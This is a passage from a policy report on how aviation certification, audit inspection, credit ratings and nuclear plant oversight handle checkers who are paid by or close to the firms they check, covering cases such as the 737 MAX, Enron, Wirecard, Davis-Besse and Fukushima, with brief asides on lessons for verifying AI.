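Some failures came from delegation itself. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and one raised concerns in 2016 about faulty readings and repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing explained the concerns away, and they never reached the FAA. The international panel found that Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA only on narrow technical questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees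 once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this was no longer true.

Other failures would probably have happened even without delegation. FAA employees, not Boeing's representatives, decided what training pilots needed and what the manual should contain. They decided wrongly because they did not know how MCAS had changed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, explains that the agency relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, and that Boeing did not point out the change to MCAS. If the FAA had kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, its engineers might still have read a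 description of the weaker version.

The FAA also made mistakes with information it had. Its test pilots knew that MCAS had a wider range, but the official who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned them, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Senior managers had also overruled the agency's own specialists on other Boeing designs, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

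Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests even after the crashes. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure and were part of the review meant to make the MAX safe to fly again.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX return to service. The Act partly addresses each kind of failure. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical or novel features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency must also approve each representative a company selects and provide representatives with FAA advisers, and companies may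 not stop representatives from speaking to the FAA.

The company still pays the representatives, so the law relies partly on punishment to protect them. It allows larger fines for pressuring them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The earlier fines were small. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, little more than the discount it would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft, to settle two cases of alleged pressure on its representatives.

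The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changed products, which governs how manufacturers add new technology to old designs. The rule was one of the main weaknesses in the certification of the MAX.

### A missing set of bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The workers had made no record of removing it.

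The FAA (2026) reports that it took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Government employees had therefore been issuing the final certificate for every new MAX for about four years when the aircraft in this accident left the factory. Some accounts still present the accident as another failure of self-certification, and Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) dates Boeing's loss of the power to the accident's aftermath. A final inspection is a poor way to find missing bolts once the cabin wall covers them, so someone has to check the work, or at least the records, while the panel is still open.

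DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's oversight of production ineffective. Auditors found that the FAA did not use data to decide where to look and did not design its audits to give a comprehensive assessment, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, put the main blame on Boeing's training and supervision of its workers and named weak FAA surveillance as a contributing cause.

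After the accident, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month and placed more inspectors in Boeing's factories, a step towards the nuclear industry's use of resident inspectors. The production limit was probably a stronger incentive than any fine because it restricted how many aircraft Boeing could sell.

### Boeing gets its power back

The FAA had tried once before, in August 2023, to return to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, the inspector general faulted that attempt for lacking objective criteria and for relying on only three inspections for the 787.

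The next attempt at delegation was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks in issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months of data, the agency reported that quality findings were comparable whether it or Boeing had issued the certificate. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects the factories and argues that its staff can now look for problems earlier in production, where the missing bolts could have been found.

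Alternating weeks made the comparison fair, since Boeing's staff and the FAA certified the same models from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew they were being tested, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. A few months of ordinary production also could not reveal much about rare and hidden faults. Similar results might mean that Boeing's inspectors were as good as the government's, or that both missed the same faults.

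The FAA never withdrew Boeing's wider authority to make findings about designs. In May 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years, although such renewals can run for five.

### The European version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but it approves the company as a design organisation rather than treating the engineers as its own representatives. To qualify, the company must have a system in which engineers who did not produce a piece of work check that it meets the rules. The company itself then declares that the design complies. The agency chooses which parts to examine based on how new, complex and critical they are and how well the company has performed before. An approved company can also classify its own design changes and approve the minor ones.

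Under the European arrangement, nobody has to serve an employer and a regulator at once, so it is clearer whom each person represents. But the agency still depends on what the company reveals. A manufacturer that classed a dangerous change as minor could keep it from the agency's engineers, much as Boeing did by describing MCAS as an addition to an older system. In 2017 the European agency accepted much of the FAA's work on the MAX under a mutual agreement, so it did not provide an independent check. It did carry out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021. Stein and colleagues compared American regimes with their European and British counterparts in nine industries and found no major differences.

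### The record under delegation

Between 2010 and 2018, one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Elwell pointed out in 2019 that the airlines had carried about 7 billion passengers on 90 million flights in ten years with that single death. The FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 per cent over two decades. Manufacturers' employees made a large share of the safety findings throughout that time, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

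Delegation's contribution to the safety record is harder to determine. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contributed, and American airlines fly many Airbus aircraft designed under the European system. The figures exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. They also include many aircraft that the FAA approved before ODA existed, when it still appointed the individual engineers. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and both were grounded within two years of entering service, the 787 because its batteries caught fire. Two models are too few to condemn ODA, but the good record comes largely from aircraft approved under the older system.

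## Company accounts and credit ratings: private checkers paid by the firms they check

A company's financial auditor is an outside private firm that the company hires and pays. Its work is meant to reassure investors, whereas Boeing's engineers check designs on behalf of a regulator. American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to have an auditor. Since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected these auditors and punished poor work, an arrangement that some proposals for AI would copy. Credit rating agencies, which grade the safety of bonds, are also paid by the companies they rate, but regulators supervised them very little before the 2008 financial crisis.

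### What the auditor signs, and what Enron changed

A company's managers write its accounts. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors ask banks and customers to confirm balances, but they test only samples of transactions, so they offer "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty. At larger American companies, they also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures that should keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. If auditors have substantial doubt that a company can survive another year, they must add a warning, known as a going-concern opinion.

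Before 2002 the American accounting profession largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Enron's collapse discredited that system. Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships it treated as independent. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

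Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. DeAngelo expected the risk of losing clients to keep large auditors honest, but that risk did not deter Andersen, which lost all of its clients.

Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted in June 2002 that its accounts were false. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. The Act left auditing to private firms paid by their clients, but it requires a committee of directors who are not managers to hire, pay and supervise the auditor. It also bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the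 firm can keep the client indefinitely.

The Act also created the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them. It is legally a non-profit corporation, and its staff are not government employees. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints its five board members, approves its budget and can overturn its decisions. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers. A company still chooses its auditor, but neither of them can choose the inspector.

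Every year, PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 public clients. They visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose most audits because of apparent risk and some at random, then go through the auditor's working papers. The main finding they can make is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB publishes these findings but does not name the client. By law, its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

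In its report on the accounting firm Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that most findings of a deficient audit do not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially misstated.

### Whether inspection improves audits

The best evidence on whether PCAOB inspections improve audits comes from foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. Their auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in their clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less.

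The effect is less likely to come from other differences between countries that refuse inspectors and countries that admit them, because Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. The effect also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator. More cautious auditors could explain the increase in warnings, but caution alone would not explain why clients manipulated their earnings less.

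*The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) points to the same conclusion. Among small and midsize American firms, more frequent inspection was associated with more rigorous decisions by auditors and with a split in audit fees, so clients may have paid for some of the extra care.

The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. They give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

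| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. Their combined rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives earlier figures of 12 per cent for 2020 and 16 per cent for 2021. The rise and fall may reflect changes in the quality of audits or in how strict inspectors were. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the rates do not describe a firm's work as a whole.

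George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, suspects leniency. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17 per cent in 2025, and puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but not this one. It also approved the four reports on dates spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. The board's new chairman and the SEC's chief accountant are both former partners at EY, the firm whose rate fell furthest.

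Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts confidential. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Two facts suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. The PCAOB's acting chairman was already describing better preliminary results in 2025, before the new board took office, and BDO and Grant Thornton, which have much less political influence, improved too. None of this explains why the Big Four's rate fell by more than half in a single year.

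Firms can also prepare for an inspection without improving their other audits. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then went back over the working papers for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

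In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced most of the PCAOB's board. In January the SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis as chairman. He had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there.

The PCAOB's budget was about $400 million in 2025, and the SEC (2026) approved $362.1 million for 2026. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the $350 million budget still needs the SEC's approval. It would bring the total cut to about one-eighth in two years. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the staff was due to fall from 864 to 817 during 2026.

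The PCAOB keeps all its legal powers but has punished auditors much less since its previous chair left in July 2025. It completed 28 cases over audit work that year before the chair left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The first 28 cases accounted for $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. The SEC is hiring its own team to pursue auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it may take over as the main enforcer. One argument for the change is that the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, which gives accused firms a reason to prolong them.

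But the board does not seem to be giving up enforcement. In September a federal court rejected a challenge by two auditors facing discipline, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026). In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

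In a June speech, published as *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis also proposed that inspections concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use reviews of individual audits mainly to test whether that system works. Logothetis gave the example of Andersen, where people had known the right accounting answer but the firm had no reliable way to make sure it was adopted. The PCAOB hopes to start a trial in 2027 and introduce the approach fully in 2028, according to its *Supplemental Request for Comment*. The approach could catch problems that affect hundreds of audits at once, but it carries the risk seen in the PIP breast implant case, that a system looks sound on paper but doesn't work in practice. How well it works will depend heavily on how many individual audits inspectors still review.

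The board has already weakened the standard that the new inspections will rely on. The original version, adopted in 2024, required firms with more than 100 public clients to appoint an outsider to review how they judged their own quality controls. The PCAOB dropped this requirement in September 2026. According to Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Logothetis reasoned that a reviewer whom the firm chose, paid and could remove would have an incentive to protect the relationship. The same objection applies to company audits. The board considered it impractical for private firms to have the reviewer appointed by someone else. Investors' representatives wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. The SEC approved the weaker standard on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, and it takes effect on 15 December.

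### Wirecard and FTX

A private auditor, a private enforcement panel and a public regulator in Germany all failed to stop the fraud at Wirecard, a payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency a few days later.

EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Much of the missing money was supposedly in trustee accounts in Asia. Asking a bank directly whether it holds a client's money is one of the most basic steps in an audit, but the Financial Times reported that for several years EY did not ask the bank in Singapore and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

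The second check was the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body that examined the published accounts of listed companies under an agreement with the German government. A levy on all listed companies funded it, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Wirecard. But it had only about 15 employees and no power to search offices or compel a company to cooperate. BaFin, the public financial regulator, asked the panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019, after the Financial Times reported allegations of false accounting. The panel had not finished when Wirecard collapsed sixteen months later.

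BaFin could have taken over the examination if it doubted the panel's work, but it waited. Meanwhile, it protected Wirecard from its critics by banning new bets against the company's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. Some BaFin employees were trading in Wirecard shares. The European Securities and Markets Authority later found weaknesses in the panel's procedures and in BaFin's independence from the finance ministry.

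The check that finally worked was also private. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in 2019 to investigate the newspaper's specific allegations. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that a large part of Wirecard's business existed. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, but KPMG had a narrow question to answer and no earlier opinions of its own to defend, and the public was waiting for its report.

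Germany responded by making the state responsible for enforcement. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts, with powers to search premises and question third parties. Companies must also change audit firms after ten years, and auditors can be liable for more in damages. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The ban probably cost EY much more than the fine. The reform fixed the panel's weak powers, but it gave more responsibility to BaFin, which had enough authority to act in 2019 and misjudged the case.

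FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Two American accounting firms, Armanino and Prager Metis, had approved the accounts of different parts of the business. FTX was privately held, so the PCAOB did not inspect those audits, and they had no second check. The SEC accused Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk from FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder. In 2024 Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 over its FTX audits, less than one ten-thousandth of the missing money, without admitting the charges. It also agreed to pay about $1.2 million in a separate case about its independence from clients.

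### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates bonds on a scale from AAA to D (default), and those rated BBB− or better are investment grade. Investors once paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. One explanation, repeated in Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), is that cheap photocopying had made it hard to sell ratings to readers.

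From 1975 the SEC recognised certain credit rating agencies, and regulators wrote rules that relied on their ratings. A bank or insurer needed less capital if it held highly rated bonds, and some funds could buy only investment-grade debt. These rules gave companies a reason to buy a good rating even if investors doubted it. They also protected the recognised agencies from new competitors. Three of them, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had more than 90 per cent of the market.

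The arrangement did the most damage with mortgage securities, which banks made by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. Moody's and S&P rated almost every ordinary American corporate bond whether or not the company paid, since they could work from public accounts, but they needed the bank's data to rate mortgage securities. A bank could therefore sound out several agencies, adjust the security until it qualified for AAA, and pay only the agencies whose answer it liked. Congress's commission on the financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Conflict of interest was only part of the reason, as the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

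### What a third agency did to ratings

Before the crisis, many politicians and investors thought that more competition would make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, where Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of the study period, 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, sea, road and pipeline transport. Because Fitch's growth varied by industry, Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had gained more ground.

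Ratings from the older agencies rose with Fitch's market share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to one in nine, with weaker statistical support. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which gain most from a good rating.

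The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in the interest rates investors demanded and were worse at predicting default. In one estimate for industries where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

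Becker and Milbourn found no evidence that Fitch grew fastest in industries that were booming or hard to judge. Its growth was not linked to an industry's borrowing or profits, and companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. The individual bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, so it was not seeking out highly rated bonds. The obvious alternative explanations do not fit, though an unmeasured cause is still possible. The study leaves out mortgage securities, so it cannot show that competition caused the failures of 2008.

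### Why competition can lower standards

Competition can work against accuracy in two ways when the checked company chooses the checker. One is shopping, which does not require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose that three careful agencies each have a one-in-four chance of rating a risky security too highly, and that their mistakes are independent. An issuer that must use a single agency gets an inflated rating 25 per cent of the time. An issuer that can preview all three ratings and publish only the best gets one whenever at least one agency errs:

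1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58 per cent.

The published ratings are much less accurate, even though every agency is as accurate as before. The EU's rule that device makers must tell a notified body about earlier refusals guards against this.

Ratings shopping cannot explain much of what Becker and Milbourn found, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn favour a second explanation, that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can gain $1 million by inflating a rating, but has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed and losing its future profits. If it expects those profits to be $15 million, the average loss from inflating is $1.5 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival cuts the expected profits to $8 million, the average loss falls to $0.8 million, and the agency does better by inflating the rating. Feedback is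 also slow, since a bond may not default until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it.

Studies of other markets have found different results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds, finds that competition makes agencies less likely to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that a single agency had dominated. They also cite evidence that competition improves the forecasts of stock analysts. These analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and they learn within months whether they were right. Competition is more likely to raise standards when the people who use a judgement choose who makes it and can soon tell whether it was good.

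### Reforms since the crisis

Congress began reforming the industry before the crisis, with a 2006 law that made it easier for new rating agencies to gain recognition and let the SEC inspect them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required yearly inspections and required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. The SEC also made banks share their data on mortgage and similar securities with rating agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish rival opinions. In the European Union, a single public authority has supervised rating agencies since 2011. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle American government claims over their pre-crisis ratings.

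Critics of licensed private verifiers for AI cite the credit rating agencies because issuers still choose and pay them. During the debate on Dodd-Frank, the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new mortgage security or similar product, so that banks could no longer shop for a rating. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first and then introduce such a system unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never set up the board.

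## Nuclear power: government inspectors stationed at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, stations at least two of its employees at every operating plant. These inspectors see as much of the plant as many of its workers do, but the company cannot choose or dismiss them. Daily contact may lead them to see problems as the plant's managers do, and the NRC has several rules to limit this risk. The industry's own reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), examines the same plants confidentially. Since May 2025 the White House has tightened its control over the NRC, which has lost hundreds of employees and decided to cut inspection hours by more than a third.

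### Resident inspectors

The NRC's predecessor began stationing inspectors at plants as a trial in 1974. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector. Federal rules require operators to give these inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The French implant maker PIP could hide its unapproved gel because its auditors announced their visits, but a nuclear operator would find it much harder to hide something from inspectors who work on site. A few AI companies have given outside evaluators similar access.

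Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and their neighbours may work there. The NRC (2022) discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC also stations inspectors at fuel facilities and requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, to keep their judgement fresh (NRC, 2026).

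The drawback of rotation is that departing inspectors take with them years of knowledge about one plant's equipment and practices. In the 1990s, the commissioners asked their staff to weigh objectivity against experience. The NRC (1997) reported that residents had become less experienced on average and that more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years.

Teams of specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit the plant to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. They do not deal with the plant's managers every day, and they may notice problems that a resident inspector has stopped seeing.

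### From a faulty pump to a shutdown

The NRC also limits how much depends on an inspector's opinion. Since 2000 it has used a system called the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced one that critics considered subjective and inconsistent. Operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors look for problems that those figures miss. Where possible, the agency grades a problem by how much it raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

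| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken pump would raise the chance of core damage by 30 in a million if it stayed broken for a whole year. That would be a yellow finding. If the pump were broken for only one month, the increase would be a twelfth as large, 2.5 in a million, and the finding would be white. The agency uses other criteria for subjects where risk is hard to quantify this way, such as security.

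The NRC responds more strongly to worse grades. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections. One white finding leads to an additional inspection, while several serious findings lead to a visit from a large inspection team and meetings with senior officials. The NRC can close a plant whose performance is unacceptable. It publishes most findings and indicators for each plant but withholds security details.

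Inspectors still use judgement at the start, when they decide whether a problem is "more than minor" and needs a formal finding. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the number of green findings differed widely between the NRC's regions, most of all in 2013. Training later narrowed the gap.

Under federal law, the NRC recovers most of its budget from operators through yearly fees, recently about $5 million per reactor, and hourly charges for inspections and licence reviews. An operator that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire different ones, so the inspectors do not face the commercial pressure that private auditors do. But hourly charges can reward slow work. President Donald Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), criticises the fact that long reviews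 bring the agency more fees, and directs it to cap what it can recover for each decision. A cap creates the opposite incentive, to finish before charges reach the limit.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and over several years the acid ate through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that this and other defects had given the plant about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the preceding year, sixty times the threshold for a red finding.

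Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout and had seen clues, including air filters that clogged with rust and boric acid and needed changing every few days. The NRC's inspector general found that in 2000 a resident had seen a company report with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid but had not followed it up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors had not understood what such signs meant. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

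NRC headquarters made a separate mistake. After engineers found cracked nozzles at similar plants, its staff drafted an order in late 2001 to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year and check for the same problem. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March, and the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The inspector general found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

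Shorter postings would probably not have prevented this failure. A new resident might have looked at the filters without preconceptions, but would have known less about how often they used to need changing. Better training in what boric acid does to steel and a specialist inspection of the lid would have helped more. The plant's good reputation is the most troubling part of the case, because a regulator that inspects less when results look good may miss slow damage that does not yet show in them.

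### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between regulating the industry and promoting it, and some retired into well-paid posts at the power companies. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified safety records. The regulator passed the engineer's name to TEPCO and took two years to make the affair public.

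In March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and described the regulator, NISA, as captured. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA did not make the company prepare for one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres, well above the ground the reactors stood on, but it did not give NISA this result until four days before the disaster.

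NISA also had inspectors stationed at the plants. Those at Fukushima Daiichi could report what they saw, but their superiors were unwilling to impose expensive changes on the industry. On-site inspectors achieve little if their agency will not act on what they report.

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2020 the new authority introduced inspections modelled on the American system, with freer access to plants. In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency*, Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, uses Fukushima as a warning about political influence on the NRC. The comparison has limits because TEPCO influenced NISA for decades, whereas the pressure on the NRC since 2025 has come mainly from the White House.

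### The industry reviews itself

American power companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing it with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Its reviewers assess whether a plant is as good as it could be, whereas NRC inspectors mainly check that it meets the rules.

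The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that another serious accident at any plant could end public support for all of them. Even well-run companies also have a financial reason to worry about badly run ones. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute, currently up to about $160 million for each of its reactors.

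INPO uses that worry to put pressure on chief executives. Rees describes yearly meetings at which INPO's president told them, in front of their peers, how each plant had scored. An executive could dismiss a regulator's complaint as bureaucratic, but it was harder to dismiss the opinion of people who ran the same kind of plant. Good grades also lower a plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by the power companies and requires its members to belong to INPO.

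Peer pressure was not always enough to make a company fix its plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, made few real changes. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its managers, and the company's two most senior executives left within months. Rees concluded that INPO needed the NRC behind it, because the NRC could shut a plant whose owner ignored INPO's criticism.

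The public does not see INPO's grades or its detailed reports. The NRC can read the reports. A campaign group sued for the agency's copies, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy encourages employees to speak openly about mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades plants fairly. This conflicts with ACUS's advice that private schemes should tell the public about as much as government inspection would. The NRC partly makes up for this by publishing its own findings.

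INPO's contribution to safety is hard to measure. Plants improved greatly after 1979, but the NRC was becoming stricter at the same time, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO's reviewers also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The arrangement may also be hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. It noted that nuclear operators had shared information freely because few of them competed directly, whereas oil companies guarded their technology from rivals.

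### The White House takes more control

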